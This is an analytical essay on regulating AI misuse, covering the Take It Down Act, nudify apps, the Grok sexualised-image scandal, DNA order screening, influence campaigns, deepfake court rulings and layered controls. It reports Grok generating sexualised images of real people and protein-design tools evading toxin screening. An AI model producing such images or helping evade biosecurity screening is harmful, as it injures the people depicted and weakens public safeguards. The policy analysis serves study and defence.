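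### Deadlines, appeals and over-removal

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a strong incentive to delete nearly everything people complain about, even when the complaint is probably invalid. Suppose a request has only a 5 percent chance of being valid, and the FTC would discover any mistake. Leaving the picture up has an expected cost of about $2,650, while deleting it costs almost nothing, because the Act shields platforms from liability for good-faith removals.

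The Act gives the person who posted the picture no way to appeal and sets no penalty for false requests. It includes an exception for matters of public concern in its criminal provisions but not in its removal duty. A public figure could therefore demand the removal of a newsworthy photograph that was legal to publish.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, handles complaints differently.

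| | Take It Down Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Intimate images without consent, real or faked | Anything illegal under EU or national law |
| Deadline | 48 hours | No fixed number of hours, but platforms must act promptly |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts against known identical copies | No general duty to search for illegal content |
| Rights of the person who posted it | None | An explanation and a way to contest the decision |
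| Duties before any complaint | A clear way to request removal | The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover |

A European victim may wait longer than 48 hours, but someone whose picture was wrongly removed has a much better chance of getting it restored. For AI, the more important difference is probably the duty to assess risks, which applies to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and covers how a service is designed. A regulator can therefore ask why a company launched an image tool without safeguards, even if the company has deleted every reported picture.

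### Nudify apps and Grok

"Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In 2025 Indicator studied 85 websites offering this and found that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. These suppliers were large companies within easy reach of American law, while the sites' operators were often obscure.

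App stores are another gatekeeper, since Apple and Google control most of what people install on their phones. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people in photographs. Together the apps had more than 700 million downloads, though many of them were general image editors that people also used for innocent purposes. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the group contacted it. Both companies take a commission on sales, so they have little financial incentive to search thoroughly for such apps.

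On 20 May 2026 the FTC warned 12 nudify companies that they seemed to be violating the Take It Down Act. In its letters, the FTC treated the companies as "covered platforms" and objected that they offer no way to request removal. This is an awkward use of the law, because a company could add a request form and keep selling fake nudes. Minnesota tried to ban the technology itself. xAI sued to block the ban in July 2026, and Masnick (2026), a critic of both xAI and the apps, thinks xAI has a good case because the ban is far too broad.

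xAI had by then been through the largest scandal of this kind. In late December 2025 users of X began asking its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok published the results in its replies. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) describe how Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, played along at first and later said that anyone making illegal material would face consequences. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a sample of 20,000 pictures and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

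On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tool in public replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would stop editing real people into revealing clothes, and on 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the DSA. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but the apps stayed in both stores.

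At first, the restrictions mostly moved the activity from one Musk product to another, because Grok's separate app still made such pictures after the X account had begun refusing. Reuters reporters who uploaded photographs of themselves got sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month. In some requests, they said that the person pictured hadn't agreed. The tests were small, but they give regulators good reason to check every route to a model before accepting that a company has fixed the problem.

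Grok's makers could also help identify offenders, which the maker of a downloadable model usually can't do. Masnick and colleagues write that police arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them.

### Hosts, payment firms and sites abroad

A small foreign site can ignore letters from the FTC, but it still needs a domain name, a host and usually a way to take payments. MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider.

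In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains CFake.com and SOCFake.com, the first such seizure under the Take It Down Act. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators had counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people. Seizing a domain redirects the address without deleting the files, so the operators could have reopened under another name. The arrest of an alleged administrator in Nice makes that less likely. But the case needed a tip from Italian police, evidence-sharing under an international treaty and cooperation across three countries. Governments will make that effort for a site with 4 million monthly views and pictures of heads of state, but probably not for one that shows fake images of a private person to her colleagues.

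Payment companies can move much faster. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard cut off Pornhub after a newspaper column about abuse videos on the site, and within days Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its library. But in July 2025 the game store itch.io, under pressure from payment processors, hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones, while it reviewed them. A developer who loses income this way can't challenge the decision in court as easily as a government order, and the card companies have little reason to examine each game.

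### Screening DNA orders

A chatbot's developer has to judge whether an ambiguous conversation about viruses is dangerous. A company that manufactures DNA to order receives an exact sequence, a name and a delivery address. Most large manufacturers screen their orders, roughly as follows:

1. The seller checks who the customer is and whether they work at a genuine laboratory.
2. Software divides the sequence into short stretches, between 50 and 200 letters long under recent American guidance. It also translates them into the proteins they would produce, because many different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.
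3. The software looks for the closest match in a database and raises a flag if that match is a controlled pathogen or toxin.
4. A biologist reviews the flagged order. The seller may then ask the customer to explain it, refuse it or report it.

Customers can evade weak screening of DNA orders. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT tested this with the FBI's approval by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus under a false name. Of 38 providers, 36 sent them. A customer can also split an order among several companies, which generally don't compare orders. A developer can similarly split a training run among cloud providers. Benchtop machines that print DNA in the buyer's laboratory could eventually let buyers avoid sellers' screening, unless the machines do the screening.

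AI makes the matching step harder. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that protein-design programs could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have been toxic.

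At the start of 2026, neither the United States nor the EU had a law requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The Biden administration's 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screened, but it didn't cover privately funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening.

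Europe already has a comparable rule for explosives. Since 2021, online marketplaces have had to report purchases of certain chemicals within 24 hours of judging them suspicious. The rule applies whether the buyer got the recipe from a chatbot, a book or a friend. Because rules on physical materials don't require proof that AI played a part, they still work when a model is new or unmonitored. They don't prevent harms that need no special materials, such as fraud.

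### What OpenAI saw of two influence campaigns

Influence campaigns pass through many channels, and each company sees only its own part. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI learned from these reports about activities it could not have observed directly.

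In one report, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one of these events took place. A Polish news site covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. The deception spread through schools, news outlets and a politician, none of whom OpenAI could see or control. OpenAI had to check the reports against outside evidence, because the operators sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused.

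The same operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own research. A watermark detector would not have flagged that research. ChatGPT did write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

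The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention. The Middle East Monitor, which had published several of the fake journalists, took down their author pages. Daily Kos, where anyone can post in the community section, left their articles up.

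In these campaigns, editors were better placed than social networks to stop the material that spread furthest. An editor can ask an unknown contributor for proof of identity, which requires no AI law. But small outlets have little time for such checks, and AI removes one old warning sign, unconvincing writing. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly.

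Providers' logs are still a useful source of leads. In August 2026 OpenAI described another Russian campaign, in which AI-generated social media posts had led its investigators to a much broader operation with a small audience. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Russian and Chinese networks were already using OpenAI's tools to write comments and translate articles. These reports cover only people careless enough to use a hosted American service. The Russian operators had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. After OpenAI banned their accounts, they could open new ones or switch to an open-weight model.

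### Free-speech rulings on election deepfakes

Several American states have passed laws against political deepfakes, and federal courts have struck some of them down regardless of who had to comply. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of their users' posts. The state's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in 2026. Section 230 poses less of a problem for the removal duty in the Take It Down Act, a federal law, because Congress can make exceptions to its own laws.

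California's other law, AB 2839, let people sue those who distributed the material. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, challenged both laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) blocked AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025), but found that the state could have used less restrictive means. The law also compelled speech, because satirists could avoid liability only by labelling their jokes. Mendez wrote that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections, but that "censorship or legislative fiat" could not quash them, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

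Hawaii's Act 191 also put the duty on speakers. From February of each election year until the general election, it barred people from recklessly distributing realistic fake media about candidates. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), to be safe, a satirist had to put a disclaimer on an image at least as large as its largest text, or show one throughout a video. Dawn O'Brien, who sued alongside the satirical site The Babylon Bee, wanted to post an AI picture of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels", but held back because she didn't want to add the disclaimer or risk prosecution.

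In that case, *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, Judge Shanlyn Park ruled that the law discriminated by content and by speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026). The law exempted broadcasters, as well as platforms unless they knew that material was deceptive and intended to deceive residents. Exemptions like these make a law easier on companies, but they also make it look more like a burden on particular speakers. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge in Montana ruled in September 2026 for a political committee accused of breaking another new deepfake election law.

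Laws on intimate images have fared better in court. The supreme courts of Illinois and Minnesota have upheld state laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, partly because the privacy interest is strong and the images contribute little to public debate. The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions are similar and include an exception for matters of public concern, so they are probably more likely to be upheld than its removal duty.

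Election deepfake laws are also hard to enforce against the people who worry legislators most. O'Brien, who is subject to Hawaii's law, did not share her picture, but a Russian operator with a forged document and a false name has much less reason to fear prosecution there.

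## Upstream or downstream: the positions tested on five cases

Some writers on AI policy want the main controls upstream, on chips and model developers, while others want them downstream, where people use or spread what a model produces. A third group expects any single control to fail and wants governments to combine several. Laws on election deepfakes tend to restrain satirists and miss foreign operatives, which is an argument for upstream controls. The case for downstream controls is stronger with chips, because restricting them affects foreign governments but also holds back hospitals and universities.

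### The case for acting upstream

Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of AI can't by themselves deal with the most severe risks. A regulator won't find every copy of a model, and the damage can spread far beyond where it was used. They add that a developer may run a dangerous model inside its own company before outsiders have access, so a rule that starts at public release would come too late. Future models might also copy themselves between machines like a computer worm. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that a government has a better chance of noticing it in time.

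They want rules on development to supplement rules on use, and they expect compute controls to weaken as each ability gets cheaper to reproduce. The controls would mostly delay the spread of an ability, and society would have to use that time to prepare.

The best objection applies when a government tries to keep control for longer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI abilities are more like this imaginary uranium than the real kind. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

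In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect the controls to escalate for the same reason. To keep everyone from getting an ability, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then hosted access too, probably through licences. They also call the strategy brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

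This argument is strong against trying to restrict a fixed ability forever, but much weaker against delaying its spread, which Toner supports. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to everyone. During that time, defenders know roughly what is coming and can train the staff of power companies, stockpile protective equipment or improve the screening of DNA orders. Her argument leaves out the danger that an AI system escapes human control, because she doubts adaptation would work as well against it.

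### The case for acting downstream

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model can lack the information needed to identify a harmful request. An email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline may be ordinary office business or phishing. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write every email that could be phishing would have to refuse to write emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better placed to catch the attack, and they work just as well if a person wrote the message.

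Disinformation raises the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did. A propagandist could ask a perfectly honest model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse images and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They see some use in safety training, but they claim that the main defences against misuse have to be elsewhere.

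Their later work extends this into a general policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the main approach to catastrophic risk. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want a broad set of defences with resilience at the centre.

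Kapoor and Narayanan find computer security the most encouraging precedent. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have often benefited more than attackers because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

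A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safeguards belong downstream but objects to any blanket rule about where they should go. Biology illustrates the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be sure of not helping a terrorist. The filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance* has since shown a less drastic option, removing much of a model's knowledge of dangerous virology with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. Neither filtering nor a downstream safeguard such as an email scanner gives certainty.

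The premise about context is also weaker for hosted models. A provider may learn little from a single request but can learn much more from an account with hundreds of them, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out. OpenAI could even read the Russian operators' progress reports to their superiors.

The most serious difficulty is getting thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to build resilience when many of them are short of money. An upstream rule needs action from only a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government isn't known for doing this kind of coordination well. If governments keep neglecting resilience, the downstream position amounts to accepting the risk.

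### The case for combining controls

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, cites smuggling and DeepSeek's efficient models as failures of chip controls and concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It recommends three layers: compute thresholds for training, limits on who can run which queries on a model and at what scale, and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to get around all three.

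These layers are less varied than they seem. A Chinese developer that trains its own model on its own chips, outside the reach of American inspectors, avoids all of them, and so does a person who downloads the finished model. Chatham House also acknowledges that American or Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure, so the controls last only as long as the American or Chinese government wants them to.

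Layers of regulation also cost money and restrict lawful activity, which is a reason to add them selectively. For models that other people modify, Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and some duties on the original developers. They would regulate modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

### The five cases

| Case | Who can observe the wrong | Who can stop it | Lawful activity lost | Where it would move |
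|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state's frontier model | Chip sellers, cloud providers and export officials | Chip and equipment makers before delivery, cloud providers during training | Medical research and ordinary business in that country | Smugglers, data centres in third countries, home-made chips |
| Faked sexual picture | The woman, her colleagues and the platform | A hosted image service before the picture exists, the platform after someone posts it | Some consensual and newsworthy images | Home computers, private chats, foreign sites |
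| Help with a biological weapon | The developer in tests, DNA sellers in orders | The developer before release, DNA sellers before shipping | Some help for students, doctors and researchers | Other open-weight models, sellers with weak screening |
| Forged official documents | The model's host, editors and platforms, each in part | Editors and platforms | Some satire and anonymous publishing | Open-weight models, new accounts, careless outlets |
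| Copied books | The developer, and courts that obtain its records | The developer before training, courts mostly by awarding damages | Some research and training that fair use would permit | Countries with looser copyright law, synthetic data |

Upstream control works best against the rival state. Nobody downstream has a reason to object when a foreign company trains a model, and the model may not have harmed anyone yet. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Kapoor and Narayanan call them a modest intervention. But given the scale of smuggling and DeepSeek's success, a government should expect export controls to delay a rival rather than stop it.

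Narayanan and Kapoor corrected what their essay said about cases like the faked picture. It had listed intimate images among the exceptions that a model can identify as harmful, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think refusing all nudes is often worthwhile, because the public loses far less than it would if models refused to write emails. A hosted service can apply a narrower rule and refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, which still allows most adult fiction and art.

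That refusal does not affect an image model run on a home computer, and Narayanan and Kapoor judged the added risk from open models to be substantial for this harm. The woman therefore also needs the platform's removal duty. Removal works no matter how the maker produced the picture, but it usually comes after some of her colleagues have seen it. If a legislator had to choose one point, the removal duty would probably help her more. But there is little reason to choose only one, since the refusal imposes so little burden.

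The biological weapon is the best case for combining upstream and downstream controls. The developer can act before anyone has the model, and a mistake could be irreversible. Toner quotes OpenAI's assessment that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so it is risky to rely on the difficulty of laboratory work to stop them. But a developer that withholds its weights controls only its own model, while a DNA seller can refuse a dangerous order whichever model, book or colleague helped the customer. The delay from withholding the weights is much more useful if governments use the time to require DNA sellers to screen orders.

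Upstream controls can do almost nothing about the forged documents, because writing a few pages takes very little computing. Downstream, the parties who can see the campaign can't always stop it. OpenAI could read the operators' plans and close their accounts, but it couldn't withdraw an article from a news site, and the editors who could knew nothing about the plans. Quick warnings from AI companies to editors and platforms would probably help more than another labelling rule. They would also avoid the need for a legal definition of falsehood, which Curl and Rozenshtein consider extraordinarily difficult to write in an objective, consistent and apolitical way.

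The case of the copied books doesn't fit the debate very well. The developer commits the wrong when it makes the copies, and no later rule can reverse that. A chip seller can't tell which books a customer is using. An output filter can stop the model from reproducing a novel, but the author still hasn't been asked or paid. The rules therefore have to cover how the developer handles data, and courts have to be able to demand the records. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't really conflict with this, because it is about people misusing a finished model.

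### When layers add protection

Suppose a faked picture has to pass three controls, each of which stops 70 percent of such pictures. If the controls fail independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, get through all three. Now suppose the controls are a check at upload, a platform's label and a warning in the viewer's browser, and all three look for the same watermark. A picture without the watermark passes them all, so up to 30 percent can get through, the same as with one control.

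Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Say 20 percent of the pictures have no watermark, and each control also misses one in eight of the rest for reasons of its own. Each control still stops 70 percent overall, because 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7. The share that passes all three is

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/8)³ ≈ 0.202

or about 20 percent. A fourth control that looks for the same watermark would make almost no difference. An unrelated control that caught only half of all the pictures, marked or not, would cut the figure to about 10 percent.

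Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about techniques for making AI systems behave safely. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and 10 percent of the time if perfectly correlated. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons. They compared seven techniques with seven ways of failing and tentatively found that the techniques shared many weaknesses.

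Several of the legal controls on AI also share weaknesses:

- Request screening, logging and account bans all stop working once someone has the weights.
- Watermark detectors and many platform labels depend on the generator having marked the file.
- Hash lists on different platforms all depend on someone having found and reported the first copy.
- Chip licences and customer checks at cloud companies can both fail if a front company hides the real buyer.

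Using AI to check AI can create another shared weakness. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people separately write versions of the same program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who found substantial overlap in the failures of 48 versions written by AI coding agents using 23 models. It also cites research that found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company that screens requests with one model and answers them with a closely related one may therefore have less protection than two independent layers would provide.

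A change of administration can remove several layers of regulation at once. Within about four months of returning to office in 2025, the Trump administration revoked the federal training threshold and announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The EU's threshold stayed in place because it didn't depend on US policy.

The multiplication also works only if the wrongdoer has to pass every control. If a hosted service refuses 99 percent of requests for fake nudes, but half the people who want one use a downloaded model, at least half of them still succeed, because the service's refusals don't affect downloaded models.

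Model refusals and DNA order screening are closer to independent, since a DNA seller examines a sequence and a customer rather than a conversation. But independence doesn't help much if one layer barely works, and in the MIT test with disguised orders, screening stopped only about 5 percent of them. AI can also make the layers less independent if the same program helps someone both design a toxin and disguise it.

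### Lessons from chemical and nuclear controls

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, combines controls at several points. Much of it concerns precursors, the chemicals that go into making other chemicals. Manufacturers use one of them, thiodiglycol, in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. The treaty deals with such substances in three ways:

1. Factories that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals must declare them, and international inspectors can visit.
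2. Governments restrict sales of listed chemicals to countries outside the treaty.
3. Nobody may make or use any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list.

The lists and amounts give inspectors something to check. The general ban covers new chemicals and depends on purpose, so a dye factory can keep working. The combination still has gaps. Syria joined in 2013, and the treaty's investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine, a chemical with so many ordinary uses that the treaty doesn't list it.

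This approach transfers fairly well to chips. Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. But chips are harder to detect at a border because they give off no radiation.

This kind of accounting works poorly for model weights. An inspector can compare how much of a chemical a factory made with how much it sold and used, and investigate any shortfall. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. The amount of precursor needed for a chemical weapon also stays about the same from year to year, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

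Sastry and colleagues identify another difference between AI and nuclear weapons. People who obtained bomb designs have often failed to build a bomb because they also needed the material and the skill. A person who obtains a model's weights can skip training, which is the expensive part.

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That is right about copying and running a model but too sweeping about training a new frontier model, which still takes an enormous number of chips. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* also overstates its case when it claims that misuse for weapons can no longer be detected because models run on local hardware. Even if nobody sees the conversation with the model, an attacker still has to obtain materials, and suppliers can report suspicious orders.

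Lawmakers have sometimes restricted freely copyable information based only on the purpose of the person sharing it. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. Chemistry teachers were therefore unaffected, but the instructions stayed online.
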